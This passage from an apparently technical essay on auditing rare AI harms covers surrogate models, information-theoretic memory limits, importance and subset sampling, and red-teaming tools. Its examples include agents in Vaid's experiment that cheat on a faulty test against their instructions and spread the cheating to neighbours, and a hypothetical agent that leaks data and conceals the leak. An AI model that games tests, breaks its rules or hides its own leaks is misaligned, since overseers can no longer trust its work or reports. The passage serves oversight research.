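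Some changes that improve steering would make a measurement inaccurate. Before training their toxicity weights, Weng and colleagues stretched the rater's scores towards 0 and 1. With their settings, a text with a 30% probability of being non-toxic had a training target of 0.4%. This trains the system to avoid borderline text, but the resulting number is no longer the probability the rater would give.

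Even without the stretching, a product of token weights is a crude toxicity detector, because whether a word is toxic often depends on the words around it. Its cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error, was 0.386, compared with 0.007 for a neural classifier. If an auditor used TRACE's probability as a measurement, it would therefore contain errors from both the HMM and the token-weight classifier, even though TRACE calculates the expectation exactly.

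Like models fitted to agent logs, an HMM can fit well on average and still be very wrong about rare events. Suppose a phrase appears in one text in 1,000, but an otherwise perfect HMM gives it a probability of one in a million. Perplexity on 32-token texts would be only about 0.02% higher than if the HMM had the correct probability.

An auditor can also estimate how often a phrase appears by counting it in the HMM's training samples. TRACE's HMM for GPT2-large required 10 million samples, which took about 18 hours to generate, and training took another two. If a phrase appears in one text in 10,000, those samples contain about 1,000 examples of it, enough to estimate the rate with a relative standard error of about 3% and no structural error. The auditor can also search the stored samples for a new phrase later. The HMM is more useful when the event is too rare to count, or when the question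 concerns a context that few samples share, but in these cases the samples also provide the least evidence that the HMM is right.

The HMMs for GeLaTo and TRACE were trained on text that the language model produced without a user's prompt. An auditor studying replies to users would therefore need to train a new HMM on such replies.

### Tests of the probabilities themselves

None of these papers compares the surrogate's event probabilities with the language model's. Sun and Meel come closest. Their system, NFA-LM, uses random sampling to handle nondeterministic automata without counting a text more than once. They compared its estimates with exact answers in the 232 of 500 cases where the exact calculation finished in time, and the largest relative error was about 0.3%. But the exact answers came from the HMM, so the test measures only computation error. They state that their guarantees "do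 not bound this HMM-to-LM approximation", and the error from that approximation is the one an auditor most needs to know.

The other evaluations measure average fit, text quality, or how well the steered text follows the rules. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* evaluates its surrogates by perplexity, which can be good even when the estimated probability of a rare event is wrong by a factor of a thousand.

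A more suitable test exists for other methods. *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2022) estimates when a given event will first occur in a sequence and measures the relative error of each estimate, |p − p̂| / p. The reference value p is exact for up to four steps ahead and comes from a much larger sampling run for longer horizons. The paper tests search and sampling methods on recurrent neural networks, an older type of sequence model, but the same procedure would work for an HMM surrogate. Reference values can also be estimated for language models. *On the Efficient Marginalization of Probabilistic Sequence Models* (2024) estimates when GPT-2 will end a sentence, up to 30 tokens ahead. Its sampling method has a sixth of the variance of ordinary sampling for the same computation.

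Researchers have worked with the language model directly when an event's probability is itself the measure of risk. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) estimates how likely a model is to reproduce a given passage almost word for word. Plain sampling is inefficient for this. If the probability is one in 1,000, it takes about 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing the event at least once. An HMM would probably be a poor substitute for the language model here, because reciting a long passage requires remembering exactly which passage it is.

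A surrogate can still help if the language model corrects its errors. Dang and colleagues use the product of an HMM and an automaton to propose text that follows a rule, then reweight the proposals using the language model's own probabilities. Their aim is better text, but the same idea can provide a measurement. Suppose G(x) is the probability that the guided system writes text x, and P(x) is the probability under the language model alone. If the guided system can write every text that satisfies the rule, and no others, then

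P(rule) = average of P(x) / G(x) over texts x drawn from G.

A poor HMM makes this average noisier but doesn't bias it. However, the answer is again an estimate from samples, and its margin of error depends on how many texts the auditor draws.

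## Where real systems carry more dependence than a narrow model can hold

More training text reduces an HMM's estimation error, but the HMM can use only a limited amount of information about the past, whatever its tables contain. The same limit applies to any model with small separators, and we can calculate it in bits.

### How many bits fit through a separator

Suppose that a separator S stands between two sets of variables, A and B. A can tell us about B only by way of S. The data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, then gives

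I(A; B) ≤ I(S; B) ≤ H(S) ≤ log₂(number of values of S).

The entropy H(S) is roughly the average number of bits needed to specify the value of S. In a model of yes-or-no variables with treewidth w, a separator in the best tree decomposition contains at most w variables, so it carries at most w bits. In an HMM, the hidden state separates past tokens from future ones, so an HMM with 4,096 states carries at most log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits from past to future.

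This limit holds even though the forward recursion keeps 4,096 probabilities that can differ for every past text, because those probabilities only mix 4,096 fixed forecasts of the future. LTLA uses the language model to choose the mixture, but it is limited in the same way. With 152,100 hidden states, it can pass on 17 bits about the text so far.

An agent that reads a random four-digit PIN and repeats it later needs log₂ 10,000 = 13.3 bits of memory, so a 4,096-state HMM can't do this reliably even if it remembers nothing else. Each hidden state has a total probability of 1 to divide among the possible PINs. Averaged over all 10,000 PINs, the HMM can therefore give the correct repetition a probability of at most 4,096/10,000, or 41%. For a six-digit code, the limit is 0.4%. Copying ten random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 10 × log₂ 50,000 = 156 bits, which would require about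 10^47 hidden states.

Each additional bit of memory quadruples the computation per step. Even the text circuit with 524,288 states carries at most 19 bits, and training may leave much of that capacity unused, as it did in Shao and Liu's image circuits.

Information that does not fit through the separator makes the model fit worse. If the two sides really share I bits and the separator has h values, then the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the model is at least

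I − log₂ h bits.

To see why, let R be the plain average of the model's h forecasts. Whatever the past was, the model gives each future at most h times its probability under R. The model's average log probability is therefore at most log₂ h bits higher than R's. Because R ignores the past, the average log probability of the true conditional distribution is at least I bits higher than R's.

### How much the two halves of a text share

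Chen's team measured how much information real text carries across its middle. In Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025), in *L²M*, the test material was Wikipedia and a collection of books published before 1919. The language model LLaMA 3.1 405B stood in for the true distribution of text. If X and Y are the two halves of a passage and q is the language model's probability, the direct estimate is the average of

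log q(Y | X) − log q(Y).

This is how much better the language model predicts the second half when given the first. The second half may begin in the middle of a sentence, but without the first half, the model treats it as the start of a text. The team used counts of token pairs to correct the estimate for the first two tokens. A second estimator avoids most of this problem by replacing q(Y) with q(Y | X′), where X′ is the first half of a different passage.

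With both estimators, the shared information grew as a power of the passage length, L^β, over thousands of tokens. For uneven splits, the fitted β ranges from about 0.6 to 0.83. At 4,096 tokens, the fitted curves give roughly 1,800 to 2,400 bits of information shared between the two parts, and an even split should share at least as much. An HMM would need about 10^542 states to carry 1,800 bits. By the bound above, a 4,096-state HMM must lose at least 0.44 bits per token on passages of this length, however well it is trained.

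Chen and colleagues think the true exponent is higher, because a language model probably uses distant text imperfectly. A smaller LLaMA model and DeepSeek V3 both gave lower estimates for long passages, but the growth still looked more like a power law than a logarithm.

Researchers disagree about the shape of the curve. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) treats power-law growth as a plausible universal property of language. But Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language*, found that a power of the logarithm of length often fits as well or better. If the same is true of the information shared between a text's two halves, very long texts need much less memory than the power law predicts. Her evidence concerns total entropy rather than shared information, and it comes from repeated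 passages, which in one novel were at most about 60 characters long. It therefore doesn't contradict the estimates at 4,096 tokens.

Tanaka-Ishii also found that text generated by GPT models differs from human text, and that the difference depends on the model, so figures from old books may not apply to an AI system's output. An auditor could repeat the measurement on text generated by the language model itself. In that case q is the true distribution, so the estimator with mismatched halves gives an upper bound on the shared information, apart from sampling error.

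Correlations between pairs of distant tokens are a poor substitute for this measurement. If a text repeats a single token chosen at random from the vocabulary, any two of its tokens are perfectly correlated at any distance, but its two halves share only the identity of that token, and a Markov chain represents the whole text exactly. Chen and colleagues also constructed two families of distributions whose pairwise correlations fade at the same rate, although the information shared between halves grows as a power of the length in one family and only as the logarithm of the length in the other.

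### Why neural networks can afford more memory

A version of the separator limit applies to neural networks too. Chen and colleagues proved that the information a network can carry from the first half of a text to the second is at most

C × (size of its stored state) + log(vocabulary size),

where C is a constant. To keep up with power-law growth, the stored state must therefore grow at least as fast as L^β. A transformer meets this condition automatically because it stores a set of numbers for every earlier token. State space models, such as Mamba, compress the past into a list of numbers whose length is fixed, so a model of any given size eventually falls behind.

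The team tested this on artificial sequences whose parts were designed to share information as the parts of a text do. GPT-2 transformers kept roughly the same error per token at every length up to 4,096. Small Mamba models did worse as sequences grew, and only much larger ones matched the transformers at the longest length. On books, a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters and a Mamba model with 130 million predicted early tokens about equally well, but the transformer predicted later ones better. A 355-million-parameter GPT-2 was worse than a 790-million-parameter Mamba on early tokens but had caught up by the end of the passage.

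Mamba needs less computation on long texts, so the team warns against concluding that it is the worse design. A large enough state also does not guarantee good predictions.

Even Mamba has far more memory than an HMM. Its memory is a list of numbers, and a list of 1,000 16-bit numbers can take 2^16,000 different values. Mamba computes only with the list it currently holds, whereas exact inference in an HMM has to sum over every possible hidden state, so it becomes intractable when the memory is large.

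### Choosing a different tree

The 12-bit limit on an HMM depends on its tree, which follows the order of the text. A model with a different tree can sometimes carry much more information between the same two halves. For the ten copied tokens, a model could link each token only to its own copy. Its graph would be ten separate pairs, with treewidth 1, but the halves would share all 156 bits. This works only if the modeller knows in advance which positions depend on each other.

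Changing the tree also can't remove the limit altogether. In any graph of treewidth w, removing some set of at most w + 1 variables splits the rest into two parts, each with at least about a third of what remains. In a low-treewidth model, these parts must therefore share little information. Such a split is hard to find in ordinary text because neighbouring words depend strongly on each other, so parts that separate them probably share even more information than the two halves of the text do. The removed set would have to contain more than a hundred tokens to carry 1,800 bits.

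*The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits* tests how much the choice of tree matters. Its artificial sequences have 32 tokens, half of which are copies of the other half. In one dataset, each random token is immediately repeated. In the other, 16 random tokens come first and the same 16 follow. The paper trained circuits with two vtrees that differ only in which positions they group together. This table gives the average loss in nats per token, where lower is better:

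| Data | Vtree pairing neighbours | Vtree pairing positions 16 apart | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate copies | 3.158 | 6.283 | 3.018 |
| Copies 16 tokens later | 6.297 | 3.144 | 3.018 |

No model can predict the random tokens, so the loss cannot reach zero. If the vocabulary has 512 tokens, a perfect copier would score 3.018, the same as the transformer, and guessing uniformly would score 6.24. On that reading, the circuits with the wrong vtree learned nothing useful about the copying.

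The separator limit explains this failure. The vtree that pairs neighbours splits the sequence into its first 16 and last 16 tokens. In the second dataset, this split separates every token from its copy. There are 512 possible tokens, or 9 bits each, so the circuit would have to carry 16 × 9 = 144 bits through one sum node, which would need 2^144 inputs. The other vtree gives each token and its copy their own node, which has to carry only 9 bits.

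A transformer's attention selects which earlier tokens to use based on the text, so the same design can handle both datasets, whereas a circuit's vtree is fixed before the circuit processes any text. One possible remedy is to train several circuits with different vtrees and mix them with a sum node. The mixture is still decomposable, so its marginals are still exact, but its circuits no longer share a vtree, which makes it harder to multiply the mixture by a circuit that represents a rule.

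On a mixture of the two copying datasets, mixing vtrees reduced the loss from 6.22 for the best single vtree to 5.43. On a collection of air-travel queries, the loss fell from 6.98 to about 6.76. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, the loss was 6.527 both before and after mixing nine vtrees. These circuits had only eight hidden alternatives at each split, enough for 3 bits, so larger circuits might benefit more. The paper calls training such mixtures an open problem.

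Fixed routing may not be the main difficulty on ordinary text. When transformers in the paper had to pass information along a fixed tree, their loss on the Penn Treebank rose only from 3.818 to 3.827 with one tree and to 3.871 with another.

Another difficulty is that a circuit's predictions are weighted averages of fixed distributions. The paper also tested HMMs that turn the probabilities of the hidden states into a score for each token, then convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, as transformers do. This brought the HMM roughly level with a two-layer transformer on the Penn Treebank, though not on a larger set of Wikipedia text. But it would be little help to an auditor, because the backward recursion can compute exact sums over future text only when predictions are weighted averages, and softmax predictions are not.

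### Settling for an approximation

A small model that approximates the behaviour distribution might be enough for an auditor, but even that is hard to find in the worst case. *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Probabilistic Circuits* (Leland and Choi, 2025) proves that, for every type of model that can compute marginals quickly, finding one within any fixed total variation distance below 1/4 of a given distribution is NP-hard. This is a loose standard, because a model at a distance of almost 1/4 can get a rate wrong by almost 25 percentage points.

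The proof hides a logic problem in a distribution. Take a formula f over yes-or-no variables X₁ to Xₙ, add another variable Y, and keep only the cases of two kinds:

- Y is true and the other variables satisfy f.
- Y is false and X₁ to Xₙ are all true.

We give all these cases equal probability. If f has no solution, only the case with Y false remains, so P(Y) = 0. If f has a solution, at least half of the cases have Y true, so P(Y) is at least 1/2. A model within 1/4 of this distribution would give Y a probability below 1/4 if f has no solution and above 1/4 if it has one, so a single marginal query would solve an NP-complete problem.

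Approximation doesn't avoid the larger circuits that determinism can require either, and an auditor may need determinism to find the most probable case. Leland and Choi describe distributions over n² variables that a decomposable circuit of size about n² can represent. Any circuit that is also deterministic needs size exponential in n to come within a distance of about 1/16 of these distributions. Unlike the NP-hardness result, this result doesn't rely on any unproved assumption about the difficulty of computation.

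A small total variation distance is not enough to ensure accurate probability estimates for rare harms either. Leland and Choi show that the relative error in a probability can be arbitrarily large however small the distance is.

These worst-case results show that no efficient method works for every distribution unless P = NP, but an agent's logs may be much easier to approximate than a distribution built from a logic problem. Leland and Choi leave open whether a fast algorithm could learn approximations for some broad family of distributions if allowed a larger error.

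### When agents influence one another

Agents that read each other's work also depend on one another. Suppose 256 agents form a 16-by-16 grid and each agent's behaviour depends directly on its immediate neighbours. This grid has treewidth 16. With one yes-or-no fact per agent, exact inference needs at most about 34 million table entries, which is easy. With ten possible values per agent, it could need more than 10^19.

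In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) experimented on 12 networks of this size, each with 256 agents using the model gpt-5.6-luna. The agents had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating in a way their instructions forbade. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that always submitted honest code. Each agent could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round.

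Cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of all agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share in that later round was only 12%.

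Some of the networks were triangular lattices of 16 by 16 agents that wrapped around at the edges. These contain the square grid, so their treewidth is at least 16, and the wrapping roughly doubles it. In the others, Vaid reshuffled the links at random. With six neighbours per agent, these networks are far above the threshold at which a random graph's treewidth starts to grow in proportion to the graph's size, so their treewidth is probably much higher still.

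A model of how the cheating spreads would also need a variable for each agent in each round. Summing out one round at a time creates tables over about 256 variables. Moving across the lattice one column at a time creates tables over at least 80 variables (16 agents in each of five rounds), with more than 10^24 entries.

An auditor could model only the number of cheaters in each round, as a chain with at most 257 values per step, which makes inference trivial. This would be a good model if every agent were equally likely to see every other agent's work. In a lattice, the number of cheaters doesn't fully determine what happens next, because ten cheaters in a cluster have fewer honest neighbours than ten scattered ones. In Vaid's experiment, cheating reached 34% of agents in the random networks and 26% in the lattices, though the experiment had little power to detect such a difference.

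Agents can behave alike without influencing one another. If they all cheat because they face the same faulty test, one extra variable linked to every agent explains the similarity, and the treewidth is 1. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case where it is unclear whether the agents influenced one another. Unwanted behaviour seems to have spread through a shared message board, but agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat.

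Vaid's smaller experiments separate the two explanations by changing only what an agent sees. Showing gpt-5.6-luna one teammate's accepted cheat, instead of none, raised its cheating rate from 44% to 96%. This is strong evidence for a link between agents. Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so the link depends on the model. It also depends on the task, since none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem in the network experiment. An auditor may therefore need the wide network for some models and tasks but not for others.

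### How much an audit has to remember

The estimates for text greatly overstate what most audits need, because an auditor usually wants the probabilities of a few behaviours, not of every possible transcript. Let a be a label computed from the first half of a run and b a label computed from the second. By the data processing inequality, a and b share no more information than the two halves do. They also share no more than the entropy of either label. The agent with the PIN needs 13.3 bits to repeat it, but a record of whether it did so has at most 1 bit of entropy. If an auditor records twenty such yes-or-no facts about each run and divides them into two groups, the groups share at most 10 bits, which is within the 12-bit capacity of a 4,096-state HMM.

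A strong effect can involve little information. Suppose half of the agents in a network have a cheating neighbour, and 44% of those agents cheat, compared with 2% of the rest. Knowing whether an agent has a cheating neighbour would then provide only 0.21 bits of information about whether it cheats.

Long sequences of labels are less certain to fit. With ten yes-or-no facts at each of 1,000 steps, the two halves of a run could share up to 5,000 bits. They probably share far less, because many of the facts will rarely change or will depend only on recent steps, but this has to be measured. The tests on agent traces described earlier looked back only a few steps.

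The measurement would follow the method that Chen and colleagues used for text, with labels in place of tokens. The auditor should train a flexible sequence model, such as a small transformer, on the label sequences, then compare how well it predicts later labels in held-out runs with and without the earlier ones. The difference gives an estimate of the information that the earlier and later labels share. Simple counting does not work because 1,000 runs with all different first halves and all different second halves would give log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, even if the halves were independent. The auditor can then plot the model's estimate against run length. If the curve levels off well below log₂ of the surrogate's number of hidden states, capacity is probably not the problem. If it keeps rising, any fixed number of states will eventually be too small.

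Enough capacity doesn't guarantee that the surrogate remembers the right things, since a rare harm adds almost nothing to the shared information. For a particular harm, the auditor therefore needs to know how much the past still reveals about it once the surrogate's state is known. Call this remaining information I(past; harm | state). If the surrogate is otherwise correct, ignoring it changes the probability of any event defined by the past, the state and the harm by at most

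√(I(past; harm | state) / 2),

with the information in nats. Keeping this error below one percentage point requires less than 0.0002 nats.

The auditor can estimate the remaining information by training one predictor of harm on the surrogate's state alone and another on the state plus the full transcript up to that point, then taking the difference between their average losses on held-out runs. If the transcript clearly improves prediction, the state is missing something relevant, and the runs where the two predictors disagree most should help show what it is. If it doesn't, the state may be sufficient, or the second predictor may have missed relevant information in the transcript.

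## Testing an exact answer and comparing it with sampling

A surrogate can leave out a dependence that hardly affects its average fit and give a badly wrong answer to the auditor's question. The chain for the document-reading agent runs from untrusted content (U) through a privileged tool call (T) and a data leak (D) to concealment of the leak (H). In this chain, the agent conceals 29.8% of leaks whether or not the content is untrusted. Suppose again that the true rate is 90% with untrusted content and 17% without it.

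| Query | Chain | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the agent conceal a leak? | 0.351% | 0.351% |
| How often was the tool called, given a concealed leak? | 93.4% | 95.0% |
| How often does it conceal a leak in runs with untrusted content? | 0.61% | 1.85% |
| How often was untrusted content present, given a concealed leak? | 17.5% | 52.9% |

An auditor who checked only the first two answers would find nothing wrong, but the other two are too low by a factor of three. Runs with untrusted content make up only a tenth of the total but contain more than half of the concealed leaks. The chain put that share of leaks at 17.5%, which would mean that tests restricted to untrusted content miss most of them.

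### Why a close fit doesn't protect a conditional query

By the usual measure, the chain is very close to the truth. The two distributions differ only when data leaks. Leaks occur with untrusted content in 0.206% of runs and without it in 0.972%, so the total variation distance (TV) is

0.00206 × (0.9 − 0.298) + 0.00972 × (0.298 − 0.17) = 0.0025.

The chain therefore gets no event's probability wrong by more than a quarter of a percentage point. But a conditional query divides by the probability of its condition, which magnifies the error. For an event A and a condition B, with true distribution P and surrogate Q,

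P(A | B) − Q(A | B) = [P(A, B) − Q(A, B)] / P(B) + Q(A | B) × [Q(B) − P(B)] / P(B).

Neither square bracket can exceed TV in size, so

|P(A | B) − Q(A | B)| ≤ 2 × TV / P(B).

A concealed leak has probability 0.0035, which makes the bound 1.4. That guarantees nothing, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

A more careful calculation removes the factor of 2. Let q be Q(A | B), let a be the surrogate's error on A and B together, and let b be its error on B without A. The difference then equals [(1 − q) × a − q × b] / P(B), which is at most TV / P(B). For the chain, this bound is 0.71 and the actual error is 0.35.

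An auditor doesn't know the true distribution, so the distance has to come from somewhere else. Pinsker's inequality bounds it by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the quantity that model fitting tries to reduce:

TV ≤ √(divergence / 2), with the divergence in nats.

Suppose the true risk of some harm is one in a million and the auditor wants a guarantee that the surrogate's answer is within a factor of two. An answer of half the true risk is off by 5 × 10^-7, so the total variation distance must be no larger than that. Pinsker's inequality guarantees this if the divergence is at most 2 × (5 × 10^-7)² = 5 × 10^-13 nats. The number of runs needed to learn a tree-structured distribution this closely grows roughly as the number of variables divided by the permitted divergence. For four variables, that is about eight trillion runs, ignoring constants. Estimating the risk to similar precision by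 counting how often the harm occurs takes about 16 cases of harm, or 16 million runs.

The requirement is sufficient but far from necessary. The chain's overall concealment rate is correct even though its divergence from the truth is 0.0021 nats, about four billion times the permitted amount. Pinsker's inequality is also loose here, because it allows a distance of up to 0.032, thirteen times the actual one. In practice, an auditor can't use a general measure of fit to certify a rare-event query and has to test the query itself.

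### What direct sampling gives

Sampling the system directly uses no surrogate, so it has no structural error, but its precision is limited for rare events. If a harm has probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0. After n runs without the harm, the auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that its rate is below about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Showing at this confidence level that a risk is below one in a million takes about three million runs without the harm.

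Clopper–Pearson intervals extend the same reasoning to any number of failures. For example, ten failures in 10,000 runs give a 95% interval from 4.8 to 18.4 failures per 10,000. Both methods assume that each run's input is drawn independently from the stated distribution, so 10,000 attempts at the same ten tasks provide much less evidence than 10,000 different tasks.

Now compare the two approaches on 10,000 runs of the document-reading agent. On average, the log contains 118 leaks. The agent conceals 35 of them, 19 of those in runs with untrusted content. To estimate how often untrusted content and concealment occur together, counting uses only the 19 cases. The chain estimates the concealment rate from all 118 leaks, and so has less sampling error:

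| Concealed leaks with untrusted content, per 10,000 runs | Average estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 18.5 | 4.3 |
| Chain | 6.1 | 1.1 |

The true value is 18.5. The chain's estimate is four times as stable, but it settles at a third of that value. A confidence interval calculated from the chain would run from about 4 to 8 and exclude the true value, because such intervals measure only estimation error and assume the graph is correct.

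Even this chain would be a better choice than counting for logs of fewer than about 1,100 runs, because its typical error, including both bias and sampling noise, is lower. The reason to use a surrogate is to pool cases, and whether pooling helps depends on how different those cases are.

### Checking the surrogate's answer

The most direct check is to estimate the same probability from runs that the auditor kept out of the fitting. Suppose 2,000 held-out runs contain seven concealed leaks, four of them with untrusted content. If the chain were right, four or more would occur only about 2% of the time. This is reasonable evidence against the chain, and it takes half as many runs as the BIC score needed to favour the missing link.

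The auditor should choose these test queries before looking at the held-out runs. Twenty tests at the 5% level will produce one false alarm on average, even if the model is perfect. When the held-out runs contain too few cases, the auditor can collect new runs that target the suspect row. If the auditor runs the agent only on untrusted content until data has leaked 35 times, the chain predicts about 10 concealments, but the agent will produce more than 30.

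The next check is to add links that the surrogate left out and see whether the answer moves. The chain omits three. With unlimited data, adding each one alone would change the probability of untrusted content given a concealed leak as follows:

| Link added | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | 17.5% |
| Untrusted content to leak | 17.5% |
| Tool call to concealment | 17.7% |
| Untrusted content to concealment | 52.9% |

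Only one omitted link matters for this query. A tree over 200 variables omits nearly 20,000 links, but fewer than 400 of them involve either variable in a two-variable query, so those are a sensible place to start looking for it.

Testing links one at a time can miss a joint effect. If two independent conditions each hold half the time, and an agent conceals a leak only when exactly one of them holds, neither condition alone helps predict concealment. The auditor should therefore also refit the model at widths 2, 3 and so on, and compare the answers to the query rather than the average fit. If the answer changes sharply between widths 1 and 2 and then barely changes, the wider model is probably the better guide. At width 3, the four-variable model becomes the full table, and without smoothing it gives the same answers as counting. Each increase in width loses some of the pooling that made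 the surrogate useful.

Total variation distance summarises in a single number how much two fits disagree. *Total Variation Distance Meets Probabilistic Inference* gives a randomised method for estimating this distance between two networks on the same graph. It reaches any chosen relative error in polynomial time, provided the treewidth grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of variables. The method can compare the chain with the network on the wider graph, because the chain is also a network on that graph, with equal concealment rates with and without untrusted content. It can also compare fits to two batches of logs, which would help to detect a change in the agent. However, a small distance between two surrogates doesn't show that either is close to the agent.

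### Using a surrogate to choose the samples

If the system reveals the probabilities of its own outputs, they can correct a surrogate's errors, as in the earlier reweighting of text guided by a hidden Markov model. That technique is called importance sampling. To estimate a rate of harm, the auditor draws outputs x from a proposal distribution G that makes the harm more common:

P(harm) = average of h(x) × P(x) / G(x) over outputs x drawn from G,

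where h(x) is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise.

The flawed chain, conditioned on a concealed leak, can serve as the proposal for importance sampling. It draws untrusted content 17.5% of the time. Each of those draws has weight 0.001854 / 0.175 = 0.0106, and each of the others has weight 0.001652 / 0.825 = 0.0020. The average weight is 0.0035, the correct rate of concealed leaks. The weights also correct the probability of untrusted content given a concealed leak, from 17.5% to 52.9%, the share of the total weight carried by draws with untrusted content. With 1,000 draws, the relative standard error of the overall rate is about 3%. Ordinary sampling would need about 330,000 runs to match that.

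This calculation is idealised because it uses the true probability of each combination of labels. A language model gives the probability of a particular text, not of a label such as "concealed leak", so in practice the proposal has to generate complete outputs. It could be a language model guided by a hidden Markov model, or a modified copy of the system under test.

Angell and colleagues use a copy of the model, modified by adding a vector to its internal values that makes harmful answers more likely. To keep the copy closer to the original, they mix the two models' next-token probabilities, and they can also switch to the original model after the first few tokens. They search over these settings on a tenth of the test requests and pick the combination expected to give the least noisy estimate. With 1,000 samples per request, their estimates generally agreed with counts from 10,000 ordinary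 samples. Overall, they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting, and could estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

Their reference counts also came from sampling, and the comparison excludes requests that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 samples. Some of their estimates, including one of 5 × 10^-12, are far too small to confirm by counting. The method requires the model's weights, and an automated judge decides what counts as harmful, so its mistakes affect the estimates.

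The proposal must be able to produce every harmful output that the real system can produce. If the chain gave zero probability to concealment with untrusted content, the weighted average would converge on 0.17% instead of 0.35%, with no sign in the samples that anything was missing. Mixing in some of the original model prevents this. A milder problem arises when the proposal makes some harmful outputs very unlikely. Most estimates then come out too low, and an occasional one is far too high because a single draw has a very large weight. The auditor should check how much of the total comes from the few largest weights.

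Angell and colleagues tested only single replies, but they give a formula for longer conversations. If a simulated user responds the same way to both models, the user's probabilities cancel, leaving only the ratio of the two models' probabilities at each turn. The same holds for an agent's tools. But these ratios multiply, so over a long run a small mismatch at each step can make the final weights very uneven.

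### Other ways to estimate rare behaviour

Importance sampling can also search over inputs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a small transformer would rank a particular token as the most probable next token, given a random input. They chose tokens with true rates between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, measured using about four billion samples per input distribution. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 model calls, so plain sampling would almost always have returned zero.

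The two importance samplers use gradients to find inputs that favour the target token. A third method estimates the token's probability without searching for such inputs. It splits the model's final internal state into two uncorrelated parts, treats them as independent, and combines every observed first part with every observed second part. This turns n samples into n² artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that produce the token. The importance samplers did best, but this method also beat plain sampling.

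Recombining states relies on an independence assumption, much as a low-treewidth surrogate does, and can be wrong for the same reason. It can also work when search is hopeless. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output, but treating the output as random gives its probability. Their experiments used models of one to four layers, inputs made of independent tokens and single-token outputs, so they are weak evidence of how well either approach would work on an agent.

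Eshra and colleagues use subset simulation for a system that reveals only its responses. This method breaks a small probability into a product of larger ones. They score each response for severity, for example by its length. From 1,000 random prompts, they keep the 100 with the most severe responses, generate variations of those prompts that produce responses at least as severe, and repeat. For the model Qwen3-14B, the thresholds in the first two rounds were 440 and 645 tokens. About 33% of the last group reached the target of 20,000 tokens, so the estimate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.33 = 0.33%.

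With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the method took 3,700 calls to estimate a probability of 3.4 in 10,000. The same number of ordinary calls would have produced about one case. The paper compares the method with direct sampling in four settings, and in each the average of five runs fell within the Clopper–Pearson interval. The paper claims accuracy only for the range of probabilities in those comparisons. The method also needs a score that rises gradually as behaviour gets closer to the harm. Length provides one, but an auditor of data leaks would have to invent a measure of how close the agent came to leaking.

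Extreme-value statistics can extrapolate beyond the test set. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) first estimate, for each test query, the probability p that it elicits a given behaviour. They then plot −ln(−ln p) against the logarithm of how rare such a query is, and fit a straight line to the ten highest values. Suppose the top 1% of queries have an elicitation probability of at least 10^-6 and the top 0.1% at least 10^-4. Between these two thresholds, queries become ten times rarer and −ln p falls by a third. If that pattern continues, the worst query in 100,000 will elicit the behaviour with a probability of about 1.7%, compared with 0.01% for the worst in 1,000.

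Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten. Forecasts of the chance that at least one response in a whole deployment would contain a specified harmful statement were less accurate. With 1,000 queries, they were off by a factor of about 20 on average. Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword as a stand-in for harm, because sampling every query many times would have taken a lot of compute. The method also assumes that the straight line continues into a tail that the test set barely reaches, so its errors could be much larger at a billion queries.

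Some tools search for examples of a behaviour instead of estimating its rate. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) extends *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), an auditing tool that generates scenarios in which a named behaviour might appear, then measures its frequency and severity across them. BLOOM-WILT rewrites the auditor's messages in light of earlier attempts. It also steers the target model by combining its ordinary next-token probabilities with those it has when instructed to show the behaviour. Across four small models and eight behaviours, it scored higher than Bloom in 30 of 32 settings.

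These scores are a judge's ratings of how strongly a behaviour appears in the best attempt at each scenario, not probabilities. For self-harm encouragement in Qwen3.5-4B, the average rating rose from 51% to 100%. In a simpler test with single replies, Skapars and Manino counted how many ordinary samples it took to match one steered sample, and the count ranged from 11 to 898. Two behaviours needed 63 and 898 samples respectively, although the gaps between their steered and ordinary scores were similar, at 48 and 44 points.

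One natural example is enough for an auditor to refute a claim that a system never does something. The examples also show which variables a surrogate should include. But adding them to the log as ordinary runs would inflate the harm rate. The steered outputs also can't be used directly in importance sampling, even though their probabilities under both versions of the model are known. The tool forbids any token whose probability under the unsteered model is too low, so it can never produce some outputs that the real system can.

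### Bounds that hold under any dependence

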